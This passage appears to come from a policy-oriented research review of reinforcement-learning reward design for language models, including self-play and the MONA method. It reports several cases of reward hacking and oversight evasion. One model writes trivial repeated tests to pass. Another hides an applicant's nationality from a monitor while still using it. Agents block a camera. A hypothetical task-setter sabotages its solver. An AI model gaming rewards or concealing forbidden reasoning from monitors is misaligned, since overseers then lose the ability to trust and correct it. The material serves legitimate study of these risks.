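Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, applied step checks to a task closer to professional work, in which reviewers rate the risk that a clinical trial's design has biased its results. To judge whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, the model must decide whether the trial reports its assignment method, whether the method was random, whether anyone could have predicted the assignments, and whether the groups differed at the start. A fixed decision tree turns the four answers into a rating of low, moderate or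 high risk. The model earns rewards for naming the right steps, answering them correctly and giving the right final rating.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with all of these rewards gave the right rating in 87.9% of cases, and its rating followed from its own answers to the steps in 89.5%. When trained on the final rating alone, it gave the right rating in 81.5% of cases. With every reward except the one for the final rating, accuracy was 40.2%, not far above the 32.9% before training. This is surprising, because correct answers to the steps should determine the rating. Either the model did not learn to answer the steps or it did not learn to apply the tree, and the published accuracy figures are not enough to tell which.

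A larger language model wrote the reference answers for the steps after being given the correct final rating and told to justify it. A program then compared the trained model's answers with these references. The comparison is exact and easy to audit, but the larger model was given the outcome before it wrote the references. Two students checked 20 examples and found 96.7% of the step references valid, so the references may be good.

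Under the definition that Pronesti and colleagues use, an outcome reward is a special case of a process reward, as it is under the broad definition in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*.

In the later *G3PO* paper, Pronesti and colleagues note that many tasks have no reasoning steps that a program can verify, or none that it can verify at a reasonable cost.

### Reward hacking at the level of steps

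The risk-of-bias paper argues that fixed rules remove opportunities for reward hacking that learned judges leave, but it does not measure hacking. Accuracy was 81.5% with the outcome reward alone, 78.2% with added step scores from a language-model judge, and 76.8% with added step scores from a medical process reward model. The paper's text nevertheless describes the two lower results as an improvement.

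A policy can exploit a step reward without fooling the checker. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded a model for each sentence of reasoning that was faithful to a source document. The model learned to write sentences that were correct but added no information. The checker was a learned model, but even a perfect checker would have approved these sentences.

Scores can also depend on how a solution is divided into steps. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered solutions in ways that should not affect their correctness, such as inflating the number of steps. One widely used process reward model had an inflation rate of 47.6% under this change. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes more generally that every added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit, and that a single reward at the end leaves fewer ways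 to do so. A law that pushed developers from outcome rewards to step rewards could therefore make reward hacking more common.

### Process, outcome and mixed rewards in a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (July 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They compared a process reward, an outcome reward for the final answer, and three weighted mixtures of the two. The process reward is the share of a solution's steps that match the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

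| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Right answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 33.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75 |

The process reward beat the outcome reward by ten percentage points, but Palandye and colleagues caution that the gap is only indicative because each figure comes from one training run. Another run might also remove the odd dip at a process weight of 0.1. The untrained model answered without writing out its reasoning, which exaggerates the benefit of training. Larger models, which solve these problems easily, may respond differently.

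The results for reasoning were worse. On 45 questions, only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model, 60% for the mixture with a process weight of 0.9 and 56% for the untrained model. The process-trained model's solutions also differed most in length from the references. The reward was meant to increase the share of steps that matched the references, but that share fell from 79% before training to 64%. According to the paper's abstract, however, the process reward led to more valid steps and more suitable lengths.

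It is also unclear how far this process reward is process-based. The software gives the whole response a single number, and the last reference calculation normally produces the answer. In the Tyrion problem, the reference calculations are 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, so half of the "process" reward depends on reaching the right answer.

### One coding job under several labels

Suppose a coding agent spends 40 turns fixing a program that initially fails all ten of its tests. The agent earns 0.1 whenever a test newly passes and loses 0.1 whenever a passing test breaks. Four tests pass by turn 10 and three more by turn 25. In the last 15 turns, one test breaks and three others begin to pass. The rewards add up to 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9, which is the share of tests that pass at the end.

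The total must equal that share because the changes telescope. A developer can therefore truthfully describe the record as a series of step rewards or as a single outcome reward paid in instalments. (Without the deduction for broken tests, the rewards would no longer telescope.)

The developer can also change the label by moving the boundaries of the episode:

| Division of the work | What each reward grades | Label |
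|---|---|---|
| One 40-turn episode, paid as tests pass | A change during the episode | Process-based |
| One 40-turn episode, paid 0.9 at the end | The final result | Outcome-based |
| Three episodes, paid 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 at their ends | The final result of each episode | Outcome-based |
| Forty one-turn episodes | A single step that is also the final result | Either |
| One 400-turn episode of ten such repairs, paid after each | One stage of a longer job | Process-based |

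In every row, the agent could write the same code and get the same test results. Developers have to choose boundaries of this kind. In *CAST* (2026), a method for training models on puzzle games, an episode of Sokoban ends when the model solves the puzzle, gets a box permanently stuck or runs out of turns. If a stuck box didn't end the episode, getting stuck would be an event in the middle of it.

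Moving an episode boundary can also change what the model learns if credit stops at the end of each episode. Suppose that at turn 3 the agent takes a shortcut that makes four tests pass but makes the other six much harder to fix. In a 40-turn episode, the later failures can reduce the credit the shortcut receives. If the first episode ends at turn 10, only the gain of 0.4 counts, and training reinforces the shortcut. ALFWorld agents trained on milestones alone had the same problem.

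Splitting the episode that is rewarded at intermediate steps into three therefore changes its label from process-based to outcome-based, while shortening the credit horizon. Merging ten repairs into one episode changes the label from outcome-based to process-based and allows credit assignment across 400 turns. If lawmakers restricted outcome-based rewards because they feared long-range planning, these labels would put the restriction on the wrong developer.

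### What a rule could fix in advance

A rule could define an episode by what carries over from one part of the work to the next. An episode might begin when the model receives a task and end only when nothing the model has done or written, including files, messages and saved notes, can affect its later rewards. The three short coding episodes would then count as one, because each starts from the code the previous one produced. Ten unrelated repairs would count as ten episodes, as long as the developer cleared the agent's memory between them. An agent that works on the same codebase for months might never reach the end of an episode, so the rule would also need a maximum episode length.

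Alternatively, the rule could ignore the label and limit how far back any reward can assign credit. For each reward, the developer would state the earliest action it can reinforce. Counting turns alone would be a poor measure, since one turn can contain hours of thinking, and MONA's definition of a step has the same problem. A limit on the amount of text or computation between the action and the reward would be harder to evade. It would still miss the Sokoban solver, which bases the reward for one move on a long plan.

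For that reason, a rule that exempts step checks would have to specify what the checking program may read. The rule could allow only the proposed action, the state before it and a published set of rules, and exclude final answers, later events and simulations of them. A check on the format of a tool call and Lean's acceptance of a tactic would both qualify. Kim and Yun's reward would not, because it also uses the verdict on the whole proof. A milestone reward would not qualify either, because a regulator could treat it as an outcome reward for the segment it covers. As with language-model judges, the developer would need a dated record of every change, including changes to episode boundaries, because moving a boundary can change the class of every reward in a run.

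## Self-play

In self-play, copies of a model act as one another's opponents, task-setters or graders. They provide what a developer would otherwise have to find, such as an opponent of the right strength or a steady supply of problems.

### From a game's result to a single move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules and from games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value that estimates the game's result. Before each move, a search uses these outputs to simulate continuations, running more simulations for moves that lead to high-value positions. The finished game scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then moves the value estimates towards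 that score, and the move probabilities towards the share of simulations that the search gave each move.

Suppose the network gives a rook move a probability of 10%, but the search rates the positions that follow highly and uses 60% of its simulations to explore the move. Training then raises the network's probability for the move towards 60%, whether or not the program wins the game. The game's result affects the probabilities of individual moves only indirectly, by training the value estimates that guide later searches.

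In self-play, a reward based on the game's result is outcome-based under any definition. The network also has a training target for each move, which is a step-level signal based on the consequences simulated by a search. This target is not technically a reward, because the network learns to imitate the search. A rule that covered only rewards would therefore not cover the signal that changes individual moves.

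AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, and lost none of the 100 games in their match. Silver and colleagues trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### Language models that play text games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, a three-card game with at most three moves per hand. One model plays both sides and receives a reward only at the end, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. The software then subtracts the average reward for that game and role from each player's reward. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.2, a win gives each of its turns an advantage of +0.8 and a loss gives each turn −1.2.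 Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning.

Self-play training for 400 steps raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no questions from the tests. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7%. Self-play raised the average by 10.1 points for a larger Qwen model, but by only 2.0 points for an instruction-tuned Llama model and 1.4 points for a model that had already been trained on reasoning.

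Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. The win rate against one of Google's Gemini models rose from 0% to 62.5%, but scores on reasoning tests improved less than with self-play. In self-play, the win rate against a copy of the model from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. Both methods rewarded the final result of the game, so a legal definition would put them in the same class even though they trained the model differently.

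### The task-setter's reward

Other systems have one copy set tasks and another solve them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model in both roles. For tasks that ask what a program will output, training works like this:

1. The setter reads some earlier tasks and writes a new Python program and an input for it.
2. Software runs the program twice. If it works and gives the same output both times, that output becomes the answer key.
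3. The solver attempts the task several times, and software compares its answers with the key.
4. The setter earns 0 if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the success rate.

Two successes in eight attempts therefore give the setter 0.75. Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for a task that the solver gets right only once. The setter can't aim for exactly one success, because chance affects the count. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the setter's expected reward with eight attempts is

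(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

The second term is the chance that no attempt succeeds, in which case the setter gets 0 instead of 1. The expected reward is highest when p is about 0.26.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts Absolute Zero's reward formula to software repair. One copy of the model puts a bug into a real codebase and weakens the tests that would reveal it, and another copy tries to repair the code. The first copy earns −1 if the bug fails the software's validity checks. For valid bugs, its reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8 and then reduced by 0.8, which ranks tasks in the same order.

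*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a setter and a solver on mathematics problems without a program to supply the answers. The solver's most common answer is treated as correct, and the setter's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match it. The table gives each setter's reward for eight attempts, excluding R-Zero's penalty for repetitive questions.

| Attempts that match the key | Absolute Zero | Software repair | R-Zero |
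|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | Cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

### Which class the setter's reward belongs to

The setter's reward depends on how well another copy, the solver, does on the task. It does not grade how the setter wrote the task, and the setter has no result of its own to get right. A developer could call this reward process-based because the setter takes one action, writing a task, and the software measures that task's difficulty. But the software measures difficulty by having the solver attempt the task and counting how often it succeeds, as in Monte Carlo labelling. That makes the reward consequence-dependent, so Farquhar and colleagues' definition would exclude it. If a language-model judge instead read the task and predicted the success rate, the reward might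 be nearly the same, but the definition would seem to allow it.

The setter's reward also has a short horizon. Zhao and colleagues want the setter to propose tasks that maximise learning, but its reward depends on attempts made before the solver has trained on the task. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes SOAR, a method that measures learning directly by training a copy of the solver on a group of new tasks and rewarding the setter for the copy's gain in accuracy on reference problems.

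CompassPlay replaces that measurement with a forecast. It computes the direction in which training on a task would change the solver's weights, and rewards the setter if that direction is close to one that would improve the solver on reference problems. In three runs with each reward, CompassPlay's reward beat Absolute Zero's by an average of 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. In a separate experiment on formal proofs, the setter could see the theorem that defined the target direction, and 96% of its eligible tasks became near-copies of that theorem.

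A single self-play system can therefore contain several classes of signal:

| Signal | What it depends on | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a game | The final position under the rules | Outcome-based |
| Solver's reward in Absolute Zero | Whether the answer passes a check by running code | Outcome-based |
| Solver's reward in R-Zero | Whether the final answer matches the solver's most common answer | Outcome-based, but grades agreement instead of correctness |
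| Setter's reward in Absolute Zero | The solver's success rate | Consequence-dependent, but neither a step grade nor a task result |
| Setter's reward in SOAR | The solver's improvement after training | Consequence-dependent, across a training update |
| Setter's reward in CompassPlay | The predicted effect of training | A forecast of a consequence |
| Grade from a copy | The copy's prompt and what it reads | Any class |

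*J-Zero* (2026) trains a language-model judge together with the setter and the solver, so that self-play can cover tasks without checkable answers. As with any language-model judge, whether the reward is outcome-based or process-based depends on the judge's instructions and the material it is given, but here training also changes the judge.

### Results on software tasks

Wei and colleagues used self-play to train a coding model with 32 billion parameters on up to 512 processors. The model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. Throughout training, the self-play model did better than a version that learned from issue descriptions and tests prepared by people.

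They also tried a reward for the bug-setter that ignored the solver and depended only on whether the bug passed the validity checks. The results were almost as good. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4 when they trained only the solver. In both cases the two roles shared one model, so training the solver also changed the setter. With separate models, the setter's reward sometimes mattered more. R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.9, but only to 45.0 with an untrained setter. For a model twice the size, the two versions scored within two points of each other. A law that banned rewards for another copy's failures might therefore reduce performance only slightly in some systems, and it would leave the solver's outcome reward in place.

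A more recent system has a reward that depends on three models. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, found that ordinary self-play wasted most of its tasks. On 50 of 63 generated bugs, the solver's four attempts all failed or all succeeded, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. They added a stronger teacher model, which does not train. The bug-setter now earns 1 when its bug enters either of two training pools:

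- The demonstration pool takes bugs that the solver never fixes but the teacher fixes in at least two of four attempts. The solver learns from the teacher's repairs.
- The reinforcement pool takes bugs that the solver sometimes fixes, but less often than the teacher. The software fills this pool after the solver has trained on the demonstrations.

Absolute Zero's formula gives no reward for a bug that the solver never fixes, but such a bug can receive the full reward here. The reward can also depend on how the solver performs after a training update, as in SOAR.

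Liang and colleagues started from 101 software issues and a 30-billion-parameter model. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model's success rate was 27.7% before this training and 31.7% after it. On TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks that it did not train on, the rate was 11.0% before and 17.2% after. Self-play without a teacher reached 29.1% and 13.1% on the two benchmarks. Adding the teacher's demonstrations to ordinary self-play reached 29.9% and 14.7%, so the new task selection and setter's reward together account for less than half of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro. These figures are averages over repeated evaluations, which do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

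### Why self-play is hard to audit

In self-play, an auditor can't ask for the questions and answer key before training begins, as they could in ordinary training, because neither exists yet. Absolute Zero started with one program, which returned its input unchanged, and generated every later task itself. In R-Zero, the answer key also became less accurate over three rounds. Huang and colleagues checked samples of 200 questions with GPT-4o and found that the share of correct answers in the key fell from 79% to 63%. In the fourth round, the model's mathematics score dropped. They doubt that wrong answers in the key were the only cause, because their smallest model began to decline when 71% of its key was still correct.

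Rewards also change as the other copy learns. A setter that gets a reward of 0.75 for a task today gets 0 for it once the solver has mastered it. *Dr. Zero* (2026), a system for training search agents, uses this effect to push the setter towards harder questions. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver's reward drops sharply whenever a new batch of questions arrives. In SPIRAL, the two players' rewards always add up to zero, so their average stays at zero however much the model improves. To recompute a setter's reward, an auditor needs records of the original attempts. Rerunning the task would require the version of the solver that attempted it, and even that version might produce a different reward. If the solver's true success rate is 25%, it fails all eight attempts 10% of the time, and the setter then gets 0 instead of about 0.75.

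Some of the most important code in self-play, such as the filter that decides which tasks enter training, does not compute a reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied this filter, the setter's reward and the solver's reward. When the filter admitted only programs with a repeatable output, accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards tested. In the unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, the reward was close to its maximum while almost every answer was wrong. An auditor could detect this by checking a sample of answers independently, as Huang and colleagues did.

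Tasks can also affect training long after the round in which the setter wrote them. Absolute Zero stores every valid task, including those that earned no reward, and shows some of them to the setter in later rounds. Wei and colleagues turn failed repairs into new bugs. If an episode continued for as long as anything the model had written could affect its later rewards, an entire Absolute Zero training run might count as one episode.

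### Evidence about longer-range strategy

AlphaZero shows that a reward for the final result can train strong play in long games. But it uses search to look ahead during play, and a network trained on one board game does not transfer even to another. SPIRAL provides evidence about broader skills, but from much shorter games. A tic-tac-toe player makes at most five moves, and training on Kuhn Poker alone produced most of the gain on reasoning tests (43.4%, compared with 44.5% for all three games).

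Liu and colleagues also tested the model on three new games. Across these and the training games, it won 59.5% of the time against a Gemini model, up from 18.7% before training. Some of this gain probably came from learning to play at all, since the untrained model won less often than a player making random moves in two of the training games. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% of the time.

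Absolute Zero's solver gives a single answer to each task, so its results provide little evidence about plans involving many actions. Zhao and colleagues do report worrying reasoning from a Llama model, which wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They give examples but don't report how often such reasoning occurred or compare it with the same model's reasoning before training. The software agents in the other studies work through many actions, but the tests measure whether they fix the code, not whether they have become more inclined to pursue goals in other settings.

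Wei and colleagues also describe how a setter could exploit its reward. It could add code that fails at random, at the rate that maximises its reward, then obscure the whole codebase so that the solver can't find the fault. The solver would learn nothing, and the setter's reward would stay high. The strategy is theoretical, but it shows how a short credit horizon might still favour long-range effects. Ordinary tasks bring the setter less reward as the solver improves, while tasks that teach nothing bring the same reward in every round. Training could therefore reinforce a setter that holds the solver back, even though it never credits the setter for results in later rounds.

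None of these studies compares outcome-based and process-based rewards within the same self-play system. Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of an opponent that learns, because they also used fixed opponents, but those were different models with different strengths. A better test would use a frozen copy of the same model as the opponent and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

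## Training experiments on which feature of a reward produces long-range strategies

To find out which feature of a reward produces long-range strategies, an experimenter has to change that feature and keep everything else the same. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) did this with the credit horizon. It compared ordinary reinforcement learning with the MONA method, which rewards each step for its immediate result and an overseer's approval but passes no later reward back to it. Both methods used the same step rewards, but only ordinary training produced multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are needed together.

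### Writing tests and then code to pass them

In the first task, a model reads a description of a small programming problem. It writes ten tests, each with an input and the output that a correct program should return, and then writes the program. A language-model judge grades the tests for validity and correctness but ignores whether they cover the problem. The program's reward is the share of the model's tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The task represents work that a developer can only partly check, so the evaluation depends on the model being evaluated.

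Suppose the model can write ten varied tests or the same easy test ten times. All the tests are correct, so both sets earn 0.1. The program then passes 60% of the varied tests or all of the easy ones. (These figures are invented.)

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit to the tests, ordinary training | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
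| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In general, ordinary training credits an action with later rewards as well as its own, whereas MONA looks for the action that maximises

immediate reward for this step + approval for this step

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The language-model tasks use one score for both parts.

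After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was hacking the reward heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten copies of a test whose list was already in order, followed by a program that returned its input unchanged. A correct program would have been only eight characters longer, but the reward fell by 0.002 per character, so the shorter program earned 0.016 more. Later in training, the model usually repeated one test and wrote a program that returned a constant.

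The MONA model earned less of the reward measured in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The team ran each method ten times. Both models tried the easy-test strategy during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its model never found that strategy. In the invented example, however, MONA gives the two sets of tests equal credit, and when step rewards tie like this, the model's choice depends largely on what it tended to do before training.

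### Control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show what each method gives a model reason to influence. The diagram has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. In the programming task, arrows run from the choice of tests to the tests, then to the situation in which the model writes its program, then to the program's reward.

They apply a criterion that Everitt and colleagues published in 2021. A decision has an instrumental control incentive over something if, and only if, a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the decision. The theorem about MONA then follows from tracing the paths:

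- Under ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the state after that, and so on to the end. Every later reward counts for the action, so it has a control incentive over every later state and reward.
- Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. The action has a control incentive over those two rewards and the state it directly produces, but not over later states or rewards, because no path leads from them to a reward that counts.

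The theorem describes what the training objective rewards, which may differ from what the trained model tries to achieve. The objective still leaves an incentive to manipulate the overseer, for example by making a useless action look promising. The theorem also assumes that approval does not depend on later states. If it did, the diagram would need another arrow, which would reopen the path.

### Loan decisions and a hidden attribute

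In the second task, a model summarises an invented loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor, which is another language model, penalises the summary for stating or hinting at the applicant's nationality. The task represents cases where a model appears to follow an approved process but secretly uses forbidden information.

The team built the data so that using nationality would increase the reward. They marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed a random 30% of these labels and assigned every applicant a nationality that matched the resulting label. Nationality therefore always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without nationality was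 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The model with ordinary training scored well above 0.4, although the monitor detected almost nothing to penalise. To find out how, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the correct decision the same. The model's reward fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. It had learned to pass this information to its second step in disguised form. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

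In one experiment, the team reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, which showed how little the monitor had contributed. Although mentioning nationality now earned a reward, the model with ordinary training still concealed the nationality and used it. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training, and so seldom received the reward for doing so. An auditor of the original run would have found a correctly computed and logged process-based reward on every summary, but that reward had almost no effect on the strategy the model learned.

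### Reward hacking at different horizons

Camera Dropbox, a puzzle with two boxes on a four-by-four grid, was used to study longer horizons because language-model experiments with many steps were too expensive. An agent has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent receives a reward of 1 for each box, minus 0.01 per move. It can therefore earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

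To calculate approval in this task, the team worked out a policy that pushes in exactly one box and used the value of each position under that policy as the approval. They then varied the horizon, which is the number of moves over which the agent added up rewards. An agent with accurate approval and a horizon of one move behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, hacking became more likely.

Adding random errors to the approval created three ranges of horizon length. Agents with short horizons often failed to finish the task, those with medium horizons pushed in one box, and those with long horizons blocked the camera. Even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. Agents could have longer horizons without learning the hack when it was more complicated, as in a version with four partly transparent boxes where blocking the camera could take up to three of them.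 A developer choosing a horizon for a real task would have to guess how many steps the shortest serious hack takes.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network instead of a table of values. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of episodes and intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also reversed existing hacking. When the team started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to push in one box, in about as many steps as learning the task from scratch. This policy already knew the hack, so the incentive itself affected its behaviour.

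A shorter horizon is not always safer, and a longer one is not always more effective. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also learn the first half of a hack because that half happens to bring immediate reward, and then need only a short horizon to complete it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the whole hack, but because it can happen, they cannot prove that a horizon of a given length rules out all longer hacks.

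### When running a model forward supplies the approval

The most informative experiment for a legal definition kept the one-step horizon but changed the source of the approval. In the loan task, a frozen model (one not updated during training) read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary.

| Credit horizon | What the summary earns credit for | Does nationality affect the decisions? |
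|---|---|---|
| Both steps | The monitor's score and the model's later decision | Yes |
| One step | The monitor's score | No |
| One step | A frozen model's decision based on the summary | Yes |

Reward hacking returned quickly. The model in training had no incentive to help its own future decisions, but it could get more reward by writing summaries that led the frozen model to the higher-reward decision. In the causal diagram, an arrow now runs from the summary to the frozen model's decision and another from that decision to the approval, so the path that MONA was meant to cut still exists through a different model.

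This procedure is almost the same as Monte Carlo labelling, and the MONA paper rules out several methods of that kind, including Math-Shepherd. Even with γ set to 0, scores produced this way could reward a step for setting up a hack that another model completes.

The experiment does not show that every scorer trained on outcomes would have this effect. Farquhar and colleagues ran the frozen model on each summary, whereas a developer usually trains a scorer on old attempts and then uses its predictions. If those attempts contain no hacks, the scorer may not learn to reward one. The risk should be greater when the developer keeps retraining the scorer on the policy's latest attempts, because a successful hack then enters the training data. It should be smaller when the outcome check is reliable, as with proofs checked in Lean, because a step that leads to success then deserves a high score.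 A step that leads to a favourable decision on biased loan data may not deserve one.

A theorem in the paper shows that, in the extreme case where the approval amounts to the ideal potential from reward shaping, a one-step learner finds the best long-range plan. If the best policy for a flawed reward is to block the camera, such approval will train a one-step learner to block it.

Camera Dropbox complicates the lesson about label origin because its approval was also calculated from future results. That calculation assumed that a policy that pushes in only one box would take over, so blocking the camera gained nothing. In the loan task, the frozen model could be steered into completing the hack, and the approval restored the hacking. A rule that excluded both approvals would be safer than one that allowed both, but it would also exclude the Camera Dropbox approval, which worked almost perfectly.

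### Degrees of dependence on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to compute approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer computes approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects good plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the model continues | The overseer can misjudge a plan |
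| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and approve the step that leads to it |
| Completes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The model can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the model complete the task in a simulator | Prevents only hacks that depend on something the simulator lacks |
| Has the model complete the task in reality and uses the final reward | Equivalent to ordinary training |

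The main experiments used the second way, and the frozen model in the loan task illustrates the fourth. The third is the hardest for a lawmaker to address. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality, correctly predict a high reward and raise the price. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it was promising. A definition that excluded only observed outcomes would miss this case, because training strengthens the hack even though no real outcome has entered the reward.

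Farquhar and colleagues left experiments on the full range to others. Heath began this work by replacing the calculated approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two small classifiers estimated the chance that the agent would behave as intended and the chance that it would hack, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. With the best version, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath suggests that the signal may have been too weak to train any coherent behaviour, which would also explain the lack of hacking. The runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly used one random seed.

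MONA is attractive partly because it is meant to prevent hacks that nobody can recognise. Heath's design also gives up this advantage, because a developer needs examples of the hack to train the second classifier.

### Limits of the MONA experiments

Both language tasks have two steps, so they provide little evidence of how a model would plan over hundreds of steps. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current ones. It was already so good at the programming problems that the team told it to act as a "bad programmer". This left room for improvement but may have affected what it explored.

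Ordinary training doesn't always produce multi-step hacking. The team built another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected agents with a long horizon to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this and earned more, but they went back to bidding competitively, which is also how agents trained with MONA behaved. The team attributes this to the training set-up, which had two learners and much longer episodes. They also reported that ordinary training and MONA both produced safe policies in early versions of the programming task, where the starting model hardly ever tried to hack. Hacking earned more reward under a long horizon, but the model still had to find the hack and training had to make it stable.

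MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test input and returns the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, if the developer keeps steps small enough to evaluate. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable model.

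MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA would probably not have trained AlphaGo to play that move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. MONA can produce the better model when the reward is flawed, as in the programming task, but when the reward is accurate, as in Go, the short horizon gives up good strategies for little gain in safety. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring and correcting the reward was enough.

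### Planning that the training did not reward directly

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that training with a one-step horizon need not produce a model that thinks only one step ahead. If an overseer approves of actions that will lead to good results in six months, a model that can work out which actions those are will earn the most approval. Training could therefore favour long-range planning inside the model, often called in-context optimisation, even though no reward passes back to an earlier step.

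Ngo supports this with a piece of algebra. Let M(s, a) be any approval score for taking action a in state s. Define a new reward for moving from s to s′ as

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in s′)

An agent that maximises the discounted sum of R over the whole future should value each action at R plus γ times the value of the best next action. Valuing actions at M satisfies this equation because the last two terms cancel. M therefore equals the long-run value of each action under R, and the agent prefers the same actions as a one-step learner rewarded with M. This means that for every one-step approval scheme, there is a long-horizon reward with the same best policy.

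Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed with Ngo that short-horizon training does not guarantee short-sighted thinking. He still defended training on approval, because people make different mistakes when specifying approval than when specifying a long-horizon reward, even though the two schemes may be equivalent in theory. A small mistake in a long-horizon reward can make a catastrophic plan score highest, since seizing resources helps with almost any goal. A small mistake in approval is less likely to have this effect, because a person would have to approve of each action in the plan.

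Ngo replied that an overseer who trains a highly capable model has to forecast the consequences of its actions, and that the forecast itself can mislead the overseer. In one of Ngo's examples, a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, including propaganda in favour of AI, and is persuaded by it. The frozen-model experiment supports Ngo's argument when the forecast is a faithful simulation. When the approval reflects only what an overseer would see in the action, the main experiments support Shah, though neither language task required an overseer to judge a long plan.

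In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step hacking. They accept the remaining risk that a model with a strong "character" from other parts of its training may pursue hacks that MONA training never encouraged.

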